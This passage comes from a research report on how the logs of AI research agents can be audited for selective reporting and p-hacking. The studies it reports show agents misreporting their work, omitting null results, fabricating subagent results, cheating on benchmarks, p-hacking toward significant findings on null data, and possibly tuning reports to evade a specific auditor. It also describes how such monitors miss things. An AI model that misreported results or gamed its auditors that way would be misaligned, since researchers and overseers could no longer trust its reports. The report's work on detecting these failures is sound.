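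Two of the 14 types directly concern the file drawer. "Selective reporting" means leaving completed unfavourable results out of the report or its conclusion. Several of the 22 questions require the Analyzer to check for this, for example by checking whether an abandoned version of the study had results that the report omits, and whether unfavourable results appear in the conclusions even if the experiment stopped early. "Outcome-dependent design change" means that an agent changes the method, data or criteria after seeing its results, to get a better one. Siow and colleagues add that "disclosing the change does not make it pre-registered". In the tutoring study, the three missing null results would count as selective reporting, and the late switch to regular attenders would probably count as an outcome-dependent change.

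Neither definition covers a full audit of a report against its log. "Selective reporting" includes only unfavourable results, but correcting a p-value for the number of attempts requires knowing about every attempt. RIDAR also reads one transcript at a time. It can find an experiment that an agent left out of its own report, but none of its violation types covers an entire run that somebody discarded.

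To test the auditor, RIDAR, Siow and colleagues recruited 17 AI researchers to mark violations in 60 transcripts, which averaged almost 800 steps. Of RIDAR's findings, 87% matched a violation that a person had marked (precision), and RIDAR found 83% of the human-marked violations (recall). Both figures fall to a little over 70% if RIDAR must also assign the same violation type as the annotator. These scores pool all 14 types, so they do not measure how well RIDAR detects selective reporting in particular.

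They then ran the auditor on 300 other transcripts, from 50 tasks and six combinations of model and harness. It reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the transcripts. If its precision stayed at 87%, about 510 of the findings were wrong. The two most common types, misdescribing work that the agent had really done and overstating what that work showed, made up 58% of the total.

In one transcript, an agent building an image classifier reran its model selection on 40 random resamples of the data. The three models it had chosen were selected in 38, 25 and 22 of the resamples. The agent later added another model without repeating the test, then wrote that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples. This was true of only one model. A report-to-log audit finds such an error by comparing the claim with the earlier output, even when the report omits nothing.

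RIDAR's 87% is a share of findings, whereas Luo and colleagues' rates are shares of studies, so it does not show that the problem of false flags is solved. Nearly all the transcripts contained violations, which leaves almost no sound studies for measuring a false positive rate. Precision also depends on how many real violations there are to find. If a better agent committed a tenth as many violations and the auditor still reported the same number of false ones, most of the findings would be false.

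### Correcting the agent while it works

An audit after the run can only document an omission. Siow and colleagues also built a live version, in which the Analyzer reads the transcript as it grows and sends feedback to the agent. When the agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open while the Analyzer checks the final report against the whole record. The agent can then correct the report, within limits on time and the number of rounds.

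This suits selective reporting well because the repair is often easy. In the tutoring study, the agent has already run the analyses, so it would only have to add the three null results to its report and describe the finding about regular attenders as exploratory.

Siow and colleagues repeated 60 runs with live feedback and compared them with the originals. The average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. Fabricated citations, misrepresented citations and misdescribed work accounted for 198 of the total drop of 328, and the other 11 types, including selective reporting, accounted for the remaining 130. In 8 of the 60 pairs, the run with feedback ended with more violations than the original, mostly because the live auditor had not detected them.

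The live Analyzer that gave agents feedback and the one that counted the remaining violations used the same model and the same 22 questions, although the final count also had a Verifier. Part of the improvement could therefore come from agents removing only the violations this auditor notices, even if they don't intend to deceive it. People who had not seen the feedback would need to grade the same 60 pairs to settle this.

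### What the scores rest on

Most of these figures depend on people having found the faults first, which is doubtful for omissions in a transcript of 800 steps. A reader can check a false number in the report, but nothing there points to a missing experiment. An omission that both the annotator and the auditor overlook doesn't change precision or recall, and one that only the auditor finds is scored as a mistake. The annotators of RIDAR's open-ended projects at least knew the subject, because each project was based on a paper its annotator had submitted. But they also helped refine the 14 types as they worked, so the types may fit these transcripts better than they would fit new transcripts.

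People also disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments. In *Beyond fabrication*, two annotators independently labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 41. Agreement rose to 45 after the first annotator revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, only 15 labels were the same. Deciding whether an omitted experiment matters is harder than deciding whether a number matches its source, which was all these annotators had to do. A study that assigns one grader to each run, as *RECLAIM* did, cannot measure how often two graders would disagree.

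RIDAR's scores also depend on another language model. An auditor and an annotator will describe the same omission in different words, so Siow and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to decide whether the two descriptions match. They told it not to count a different omitted result as a match. If the annotator marked the missing pass rates and the auditor found only the missing comparison of average scores, the auditor should get no credit. A lenient matcher would give it credit anyway, raising both precision and recall. The matcher may also count one broad finding as covering several marked violations, so an auditor can gain recall by writing in general terms.

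The choice of auditor can change the verdict even when each auditor is consistent. *Into the Unknown* used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether each submission met the benchmark's integrity criteria. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again, with the same prompt and criteria but different software around the model. Each judge was highly consistent when it repeated its own work, but GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of the 30 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, and they disagreed on 8. A team that tried both and published the more favourable verdict would be p-hacking the audit. The plan should therefore name the auditor, its version and its prompt, and the log should contain every audit that anyone ran.

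Finally, few of these tests check for omission. GPT-6 Astra, the judge, failed submissions on 52% of the checks for a mismatch between code and paper, but on only 5% of the checks for selective reporting. It is unclear from the benchmark's figures whether the agents seldom reported selectively or the judge seldom noticed. The judge may have missed cases, since Luo and colleagues' auditor missed a third of its selective-reporting cases even when looking for nothing else.

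Testing an auditor directly would take little work. An investigator could take studies whose reports account for every analysis, then delete an analysis, an outcome or a whole run from some of the reports. The rest would be sound reports that omit only harmless items, such as a script that crashed before producing an estimate. The investigator would know the right answer for each case without annotators or a matching model, although deletions made by hand may be easier to spot than natural omissions. A team could run this test on its own logs before relying on an auditor. Even if the auditor raised no false alarms, the test would need about 300 sound reports to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%.

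## Coping with the length of the logs

The transcripts that people annotated for RIDAR averaged 797 steps, counting the model's reasoning, its commands and the results. The 300 that Siow and colleagues later audited by machine had a median of 185 tool calls, such as commands to run code or open a file, and the longest had 2,816. A reader can check the six steps of the invented tutoring transcript in a minute, but an abandoned analysis in a record of 800 steps may be almost as hard to find as one in a file drawer.

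### How long people would need

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the main question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Nine people then worked through the logs, partly with AI assistance, to find out what had gone wrong. This took over a hundred hours, according to the team's summary in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The project had five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and a repeat with another model. The log analysis therefore took about 20 hours per run if the total covered all five, or about 50 if it covered only the main runs.

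The team examined the raw model calls and all the code that the agents had saved to their repositories. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted p-hacking or selective reporting. They found five cases in which a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, had invented or misreported a result. The main agent caught all five, so readers of the papers would not have known about them. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reading logs involves discretion, and that they may have more readily noticed the failures they expected.

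Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions, each based on a single run, and one person reads each log once. A full-time reader works 1,700 hours a year. The total depends on how long one log takes:

| Assumption | Hours per log | Hours for 1,000 logs | Full-time readers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 797 steps at 30 seconds each | 6.6 | 6,600 | 4 |
| 797 steps at one minute each | 13 | 13,300 | 8 |
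| 100 hours for five runs | 20 | 20,000 | 12 |
| 100 hours for two runs | 50 | 50,000 | 29 |

If three referees each spend four hours on every paper, reviewing for the conference already takes 12,000 hours. Reading the logs at a minute per step would more than double that.

The two higher estimates are probably too high for an audit of selective reporting. Kirgis and colleagues were diagnosing failures of judgement, whereas an auditor looking for unreported analyses could skip the passages in which an agent repairs a crashing computer. But one run per submission is a very generous assumption. If every team started 40 runs, like the imaginary team studying the tutoring app, the conference would need about 470 full-time readers for a year at 20 hours a run.

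### What machine reading costs

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave agents research problems from five published machine-learning papers, with the papers' own methods removed. They call it infeasible to read logs of more than 40 million tokens by hand, so they had GPT-5 inspect the runs afterwards.

The inspector reads the log and the history of file changes. It compares the grading scripts with the originals and looks for the computation behind each reported number. It is also instructed to look for cherry-picking, such as reporting only favourable random seeds or combining the best figures from setups that could not have been used together. It then passes the run, calls it suspicious or asks for a human review.

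| Harness | Runs inspected | Pass | Suspicious | Needs review | Cost per run | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | 25 | 10 | 11 | 2 | $0.73 | 9 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 | $0.39 | 5 |
| Codex | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | $0.45 | 5 |
| Runs altered as tests | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | $0.46 | 4 |
| All | 48 | 15 | 15 | 16 | $0.59 | 7 |

The verdicts total 46, the number of runs Garikaparthi and colleagues give in their text, so two of the 48 inspections seem to have ended without a verdict.

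Garikaparthi and colleagues checked the suspicious runs by hand and found real cheating in all of them, but many of the runs marked for review were harmless. With Claude Code and Codex, the inspector settled only three of the 17 runs by itself and marked the other 14 for review. The researchers acknowledge that some cheating may also have gone unflagged.

At $0.59 and seven minutes each, inspecting 1,000 logs would cost about $590 and take under five days, or much less if several inspectors worked in parallel. Human review would take longer. Of the 40 real runs with a verdict, 16 needed review, and at that rate people would have to examine 400 of the 1,000 logs. Reading those 400 in full would take 8,000 hours. If the inspector pointed to the relevant lines and a person could settle each case in an hour, the review would take 400 hours.

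### Making the auditor read everything

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. GPT-5's window was 256,000 tokens, but Garikaparthi and colleagues found that its recall worsened and it hallucinated more beyond about 150,000. Newer models may handle longer texts, but a long log still has to be divided up, and the auditor may skip parts of it.

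Siow and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing parts of RIDAR. With a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the Verifier, RIDAR found 54% of the violations that people had marked when it was complete, but only 23% without the Analyzer, the agent that reads the transcript segment by segment. The Verifier is instructed to read the whole transcript in order, but it doesn't have to account for each part as the Analyzer does.

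The Analyzer must submit notes and answers for every segment. Even when it finds nothing wrong with a claim, it must name the record it checked and quote the deciding words. It must also check the agent's final report sentence by sentence. The software accepts no accusations until the Analyzer has finished every segment, and doesn't let it end its review until it has submitted every violation it suspects.

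Even with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the Verifier, the segment-by-segment reading found only 39% of the human-marked violations, at a precision of 93%. Adding the findings from the first 30 candidates in the Verifier's final search for omissions raised recall to 83% and lowered precision to 87%. Among the findings from candidates 16 to 30, 76% were still correct, so a longer search might well have found more. Because an auditor's recall depends partly on how long it searches, a published audit should state the limit set on the search.

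An auditor that reads in segments can also miss passages that are misleading only in combination. A sentence in the final report may look fine until someone compares it with a result from hundreds of lines earlier. This partly explains why the eight runs ended with more violations despite live feedback. The live auditor had missed 85% of the 67 violations that remained in those runs, in part because it read the transcript as it grew, and some violations were apparent only from the whole transcript.

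### How the record is organised

The same auditor can do well on one log and badly on another because of how the evidence is stored. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared records from three systems that had each built a program to classify stars of varying brightness. Their own system, DiscoveryAgent, divides a project into separate queries and saves each one with a report and, where relevant, a copy of the code. Another research system, Kosmos, left 50 bundles of notebooks (files that mix code with its output), memory transcripts and other files. A general coding agent left one large working directory of logs, code, data and figures.

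The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. Auditors then had to find the altered claims and cite evidence against them. On DiscoveryAgent's records, auditors using GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.965. They did worse on the other two systems' records, and the gap widened with cheaper models. When auditors had only the reports, F1 fell to between 0.14 and 0.32 for the three systems.

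Some of the errors that the GPT-5.6 Sol auditors missed were quite large:

| Alteration | Where the evidence was | Auditors who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: data coverage in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | In a separate output that the dataset summary only pointed to | 3 of 6 |
| Kosmos: confusion between two rare classes of star lowered from 43% to 34% | In notebook output, not in the main results table | 5 of 9 |
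| Coding agent: scores for rare classes inflated | In several summaries that mixed different versions of the program | 7 of 9 |
| Coding agent: warning about reusing the validation data deleted | Scattered across separate experiments | 0 of 3 |

The log contained the evidence in all four cases. All three auditors missed the deleted warning, which most resembles selective reporting because the altered report had no false number to look up.

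Queen and colleagues were testing their own system. Each system in the comparison had also done its own research and made its own claims, so some errors may have been easier to find for reasons other than how the records were organised. The researchers report that the advantage remained when they controlled for the difficulty and type of the altered claims. A better test would arrange one log in three ways and give each version to the same auditor with the same claims. Most of the alterations they describe concern claims in the report, so the high score does not show that auditors would find whole experiments that the report omits.

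A small trial suggests that help with searching the logs lets reviewers find many more errors. Eight human reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a paper written from a DiscoveryAgent project. Four had the paper and code, while the other four also had the full record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it. The first group found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, and the second found 3.5. Because the second group had both the record and the agent, the trial cannot separate their effects. That group also made 19 reports that matched no planted error, and it is unclear how many of these were real faults rather than false alarms.

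### Summaries and indexes

A table with one row per analysis is the simplest way to shorten a log. The harness can build it without relying on the team, by recording the run, step, outcome, sample size, estimate and p-value as the code runs.

Code recognises only the analyses its author anticipated. If the agent computes a p-value by hand, or draws a chart and judges the difference by eye, the table may have no row for that analysis. The table also does not record why the agent abandoned an analysis.

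An agent could write a more readable summary, but the summary may be selective. "Tested several specifications and found the clearest effect among regular attenders" would accurately describe the tutoring run but omit every null result. In ResearchGym, when the conversation approached 140,000 tokens, the agent wrote a summary, the software cleared the conversation, and the agent continued from the summary. If such a summary leaves out a failed experiment, the agent may omit that experiment from the report because it no longer has a record of it in view. The log should therefore keep the full conversation as well as every summary, and an auditor should treat the summaries as claims to check.

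Telling the agent at the start to list every analysis is unlikely to be enough. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both final papers exceeded the page limit. Software that lists the analyses automatically would keep doing so days into a run.

An index from claims to evidence gives, for each number in the report, the run, step, file and line where the number first appeared, and the version of the code that produced it. Each entry should link to the value itself. In the case of the inflated data coverage, the summary pointed only to another file, and half the auditors failed to find the true figure.

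Like a report-to-log audit, this index misses unreported experiments. It needs to be paired with a second index that starts from the software's table and lists where each analysis appears in the report, or marks it "unreported". Any gaps in that table will also appear in the second index.

### Random audits and triage

Conference organisers could also pick some submissions at random and have people read their complete logs. At 20 hours per submission, reading the logs for 5% of 1,000 submissions would take 1,000 hours. If a laboratory submitted 20 papers, the organisers would have a 64% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.95^20), which may discourage careless reporting even though most logs would go unread. The organisers should draw the sample only after every team has deposited its logs, and the readers should check every run on a selected team's list, including those the team did not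 use.

Random audits also give a rough estimate of how common selective reporting is. If readers found it in 5 of 50 submissions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 22%. Any particular selective study has a 95% chance that nobody reads its log.

Reading a random tenth of every log is a poor way to find rare omissions, because the reader has only a 10% chance of seeing an unreported analysis that appears in a single segment. Random segments are more useful for testing the software's table. If a reader checks 100 of them and finds no analysis missing from the table, the reader can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of segments contain a missing analysis.

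Triage means running a quick check on every log and having people read the suspicious ones. Useful warning signs include many runs for one reported result, an instruction to find supporting evidence, and an exclusion added after the first p-value was calculated. The weakness of triage is that nobody looks again at a log that passes. Honest but unusual work will attract more attention than ordinary selective reporting, and a team that knows the warning signs can avoid them.

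The organisers can offset this by also reading a random sample of the logs that passed. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 submissions are selective and the machine flags 67 of them and 243 sound ones, as Luo and colleagues' auditor would, at the price of ResearchGym's inspector:

| Stage | Logs | Human hours | Selective studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reads every log, for about $590 | 1,000 | 0 | None confirmed yet |
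| A person checks each flag for one hour | 310 | 310 | 67 |
| People read 5% of the remaining logs in full | 35 | 700 | 1 or 2 |

The total is about 1,010 hours, compared with 20,000 for reading everything. These figures are rough because they combine results from two auditors and assume that people always recognise a selective study when the machine flags it.

About 31 selective studies would still go undetected. Reading logs in full catches very few of them and takes up most of the hours, but it is the only check on what the automated auditor misses. If readers found eight selective studies among those 35 logs instead of one or two, the organisers would know that the auditor was missing far more than a third of selective studies and that they should not rely on it to clear logs.

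## Correcting the statistics for the analyses that were tried

After an auditor finds the three null results omitted from the tutoring report, a reader still has to decide how much evidence a p-value of 0.04 provides when it is the lowest of four.

### Multiplying by the number of tests

The simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests recorded in the log and caps the result at 1. Suppose an agent runs 20 tests of effects that do not exist. Each has a 0.25% chance of producing a p-value below 0.0025, so the chance that at least one does is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. Requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.0025 is the same as multiplying it by 20 and requiring the result to be below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.6 if it is the smallest of 20, and the tutoring study's 0.04 becomes 0.16.

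This correction is often too harsh. Even if the 20 tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.03 is 1 − 0.97^20, which is 46% rather than 60%. Overlap between the tests lowers that chance further. If the 20 regressions differ only in a few minor control variables, their results will nearly always agree, and the corrected p-value should be close to 0.03.

When the treatment was assigned at random, a full log allows a better correction because it contains the code for every analysis. A reader can shuffle which pupils had the app, run all 20 analyses on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value. If 180 of 1,000 shuffles give a smallest p-value of 0.03 or less, the corrected p-value is 0.18. This accounts for the overlap between the analyses without anyone measuring it.

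The reader also has to decide which analyses to count, and should include only those that could have become the reported result. Suppose an agent runs its planned analysis first and then 19 robustness checks. The planned analysis needs no correction, and multiplying its p-value by 20 would penalise the agent for checking its work. Teams that expected this penalty would run fewer checks.

The count can also be too low. Missing runs are one reason, but it can happen with a complete log too.

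### Analyses that the agent never ran

Suppose the tutoring agent prints a table of average scores by year group, sees that pupils with the app are well ahead only in Year 9, and then tests and reports only that year. The log is complete and contains a single test, so the Bonferroni correction changes nothing. But if the agent would have tested whichever gap looked largest, these forking paths make the p-value invalid. With four year groups of equal size, a useless app would produce a significant result about 19% of the time.

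A reader who notices the table in the log could multiply the p-value by four. But nobody can tell from the log whether the agent would have turned to pass rates, or compared boys with girls, if no year group had stood out.

Agents routinely look at the data before they choose an analysis. For *Inference after coding agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich had GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, analyse samples from a survey of fast-food restaurants about 3,000 times. The agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps in 94% of the runs, and it ran some analysis before writing its first script in 98% of them.

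A correction could cover the untried analyses if someone listed everything the agent might have done, but such a list is hard to write. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into 21 fixed types. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) examines part of their football referee data, in which 33% of the 1,120 decisions did not fit any of these types.

### Replaying the agent's choice

An investigator who cannot list the alternatives can still change the data slightly, run the agent again and see whether it makes the same choice. Gunsilius and colleagues built a correction on this idea:

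1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a result with a p-value of *u*. It then describes its statistical model and the hypothesis it tested.
2. The investigator draws many random subsamples, each perhaps a tenth the size of the dataset.
3. The investigator runs the agent's saved code on each subsample and sorts the subsamples into two groups. In the favourable ones, the p-value is *u* or lower. In the others, it is higher.
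4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run, analyses each subsample in whatever way it chooses.
5. Each new agent describes its analysis. Only then does it see the original description and judge whether the two match.
6. The investigator calculates *a*₁, the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chose the original analysis again, and *a*₀, the same share for the other subsamples.

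If the two shares are equal, the choice did not depend on how good the result looked, and the p-value can stand. Otherwise the corrected p-value is

H = *u*·*a*₁ / (*u*·*a*₁ + (1 − *u*)·*a*₀)

Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03, and the agent repeats its choice on 80% of the favourable subsamples and 40% of the others. Across 1,000 datasets with no real effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30 datasets are favourable, with a p-value of 0.03 or lower. The agent reports this analysis for 24 of those 30 and for 388 of the other 970, which makes 412 reports in total. The corrected p-value is therefore 24/412, or 0.058, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

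The selection multiplier is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when it looks favourable, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it. Here it is 80% divided by 41.2%, or 1.94, and multiplying 0.03 by 1.94 gives the same 0.058. The calculation doesn't use the number of tests the agent ran. The multiplier can be large for an agent that ran only one test after looking at a table, and it is 1 for an agent that ran 50 tests but would have reported the same analysis whatever the results.

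The subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. In early trials, the agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook did not match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore changed the numbers in the codebook. They also avoided the bootstrap, a standard method that draws observations with replacement, because it creates duplicates that an agent might notice.

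Replays are possible only if somebody has kept the exact prompt, files, settings, model version and final code. A full log contains all of these, so it is worth keeping one even for an agent that runs a single test. The replays should also be run soon, because a developer may withdraw the model.

### Results when nothing works

To test the correction, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after six and twelve months, and the programme affected none of them. The prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. A test planned in advance would come out significant in about 5% of such datasets. The agents reported a significant result far more often:

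| Model | Share of datasets with a significant reported result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The prompt encouraged the agents to explain their choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature, so it was not a crude request to p-hack.

With Luna, the correction reduced the rate of significant results from 98% to 5.1%. Luna repeated its original choice on about 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. Among the analyses where both shares were above zero, the median multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.003 into 0.057.

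A simulation might provoke unusual behaviour, so the researchers also used data from three published economics experiments. They either shuffled the treatment among participants or added an imaginary one, which guaranteed there was no effect to find. Luna reported a significant result for 97% of the 102 datasets, and 5.9% of the datasets still had one after correction.

The estimates behind these corrected rates are rough. In 19 of the 99 usable simulations, no replay repeated the original choice, so the method treated the result as not significant. Among the analyses that Luna repeated on at least one favourable subsample, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected p-value was 0.71 wide on average, even after 640 replays per analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore count a result as significant only if the upper confidence limit is below 0.05.

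This caution means that the method misses real effects. In further simulations, the programme did raise employment, and the table shows how often each approach gave a significant result:

| True increase in employment | Test planned in advance | Agent's chosen analysis, run on new data | Agent's result after the replay correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
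| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

If a team knows what it wants to test, planning the analysis in advance takes fewer resources than replays and gives more statistical power. If it doesn't, collecting a second dataset of the same size and running the agent's analysis on it also works better than replays. The replay correction is most useful when the agent has already explored the only data available.

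### When agents correct themselves

Agents sometimes apply a Bonferroni-style correction without being asked. In the simulations with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, and the median number of tests they counted was between 312 and 378. Luna corrected 58% of its findings. But the agents never gave the corrected p-value with the single finding the prompt asked them to return. Depending on the model, the corrected value appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the written reports on significant findings. An auditor can catch this by checking whether the headline number is the corrected one.

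The corrections are also unreliable. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it analysed subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A count of 6 would have raised the same p-value to only 0.16, so the corrected p-value depends on how many tests the agent happens to run.

Correcting for the number of tests run would not have solved this. At least a quarter of Sol's replays chose an analysis outside the original 26, so correcting for only those 26 would not have guaranteed anything. Across all the replays, the agents chose 129 different analyses, and multiplying by 129 would raise almost any p-value to 1. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

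The two corrections also guard against different errors. Suppose an agent tests the app's effect on all pupils and on regular attenders, and reports the second result only if its p-value is below 0.05. Bonferroni doubles a p-value of 0.04 to 0.08. But if the app does nothing, every p-value the agent reports for regular attenders will be below 0.05, and four-fifths of them will be 0.04 or lower. The replay correction would therefore raise the same 0.04 to about 0.8.

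Bonferroni limits how often an agent reports any false positive, as long as someone fixed the list of tests in advance, while the replay correction limits how often one particular analysis is a false positive when the agent reports it. Bonferroni might be enough for an editor who wants to limit the total number of false findings, but the replay correction is more useful to someone who is about to buy the app for regular attenders.

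### Two real datasets

Gunsilius and colleagues also replayed Luna on the immigration data that Alizadeh and colleagues had used. The prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to open a briefing with "the most compelling finding". Luna ran the same regression for six questions about welfare. All six estimates were negative, so support for welfare was lower where there were more immigrants. Luna reported the clearest negative estimate, which came from the question on support for unemployed people and had a p-value of 0.0123.

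The replays suggest that Luna's choice of analysis depended on the result. Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. When the result looked at least as significant as the original, Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose this analysis as it was overall (its selection multiplier). Its notes described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", so a reader who trusted them would have made no correction.

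The finding was still significant after correction, with a p-value of 0.030 and an upper limit on that value below 0.05. Multiplying the uncorrected p-value by six, the number of logged regressions, would have given 0.074, so in this case correcting for the number of analyses was stricter than correcting for the measured selection. The result needs some caution because there were only 46 countries and each subsample contained 16 of them, or 35%, whereas the theory assumes that subsamples are small compared with the full dataset.

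The restaurant data come from a well-known study of a minimum-wage increase in New Jersey. When asked for the most statistically compelling finding, Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). It made the same choice on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of others. The corrected p-value was 0.043, but its upper limit was 0.052, so the result narrowly failed the test.

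The replay logs also show that statistical significance depended mostly on how agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain. Agents were 2 to 12.6 times as likely to choose an option when it gave the lowest p-value. Yet two other models that reviewed the analyses judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound, so an auditor that looked only for bad methods would have passed nearly all of them.

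On the same data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. It wrote that it would not pick the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data. It also mentioned the original study in nearly a fifth of its runs, so it may have been following an analysis it remembered. Disguising the data raised its multiplier only to 1.01, which makes memory a less likely explanation. But the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulations with no effects, so a low multiplier on one task does not justify skipping the replays on another.

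### What the replay method assumes

The method relies on the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and to judge correctly whether two descriptions match. An error in either distorts both shares. For the restaurant data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check Luna's judgements. Anyone with the full log can also compare each description with the code.

It also assumes that the agent has not chosen between ways of calculating the p-value. If the agent tried three kinds of standard error for the same model and reported the most favourable, the replays would count all three as one analysis and miss the selection, but a log would show it.

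Another assumption is that the agent selects as strongly on small samples as on the full data. This could fail if the agent chooses by comparing results that are clear in 2,000 people but invisible in 200. More replays would not help, because they would only measure the behaviour on small samples more precisely. The agent must also be reasonably likely to make the same choice again, which is doubtful after a prompt such as "find me something interesting". In small studies, the samples used for replays may be too small for the agent to attempt the analysis it chose for the full data. A tenth of the tutoring data, for example, is 24 of 240 pupils.

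The subsamples must consist of independent units. Pupils in the same school share teachers, for example, so an investigator would have to sample whole schools. The method does not cover time series or maps, in which each observation depends on its neighbours.

Finally, the researchers must have fixed the prompt before seeing any results, and nobody can have steered the agent along the way. The hypothetical team that rewrote its prompt after eight pilot runs violates this condition. Replays would start from the rewritten prompt, so they could not account for the decision to rewrite it. They also would not account for a person starting 40 runs and publishing the best. If a fixed rule had picked that run, an investigator could in principle replay the entire procedure, but each replay would take 40 runs, and 240 replays would take 9,600. If a person picked it by eye, the selection cannot be replayed,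 and the list of runs is the only evidence of how much selection took place.

### How unusual is the result?

A reader may also want to know whether other competent analysts would have found much the same thing in the same data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose a measure of this called the m-value, short for multiverse value. It compares the reported result with the results of many other defensible analyses:

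m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 1.5% of the analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. Unlike a p-value, which is based on applying the same analysis to hypothetical new data, an m-value is based on applying hypothetical new analyses to the same data.

Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value from the logs of AI agents, in a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question it went as follows:

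1. A language model wrote three personas: a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws, one who wants looser laws, and a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents took on each persona. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and the log kept all of them along with the one that the agent finally chose.
3. Other agents corrected the analyses and rejected those with serious errors. About 6,000 analyses went in and 4,392 remained.
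4. The researchers compared each reported human result with these 4,392.

The whole set cost about $100, or $1.68 per agent, and it can be used for every claim about the question. At the same price per run, the 240 replays that Gunsilius and colleagues used for many of their corrections would cost about $400 per p-value.

The human results came from 897 analyses by 42 teams whose stance on immigration was known. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. One team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, so its p-value was almost zero, but its m-value was 0.03 because few other analyses of the same data gave an estimate that extreme.

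Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, which is plausible. But the figures would look similar if the agents had explored too few of the analyses that people use, because an ordinary human result can look extreme when compared with a narrow range of results. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried. In *AI “Errors”* (2026), AI models repeated a task that 164 human teams had done, and they kept to a narrow set of analyses whose results varied much less than the teams' results.

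The m-value also depends on which personas are in the comparison. If an investigator added a fiercely anti-immigration persona, strongly negative results would look more typical, though neither the data nor the published papers had changed. The personas may not work on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that agents tended towards their persona's conclusion when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues used. But with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. Alizadeh and colleagues had likewise found that an assigned opinion did not change an agent's verdict. Agents that ignore their personas will probably produce a narrower range of analyses, so more of the results from human researchers will seem unusual.

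Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for Luna's immigration finding, using 811 analyses from 60 runs. The answers to the different questions are far apart:

| Question about the finding | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often would this analysis look so significant with no effect, if someone had planned it? | p = 0.012 |
| At most, how often would the best of the six logged regressions look so significant? | 0.074 |
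| How often would it look so significant when Luna chose to report it? | 0.030 |
| How unusual is the result among analyses of the same data? | m = 0.23 |

The finding's m-value is unremarkable, even though the replays show that Luna selected the finding partly for its significance. All six of Luna's estimates were in the same direction, so the clearest one was still close to what other agents found.

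A low m-value does not mean that a result is wrong. If most analysts overlook a flaw that substantially affects the results and one team corrects it, that team's result may be the most unusual and therefore receive a low m-value. Gunsilius and colleagues found such a flaw in the immigration data, where the file Miao and colleagues distributed had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They rebuilt the file, and their results with Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to the published ones, so the error probably did little harm in this case.

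## Judging logs that may hide or misstate what the agent did

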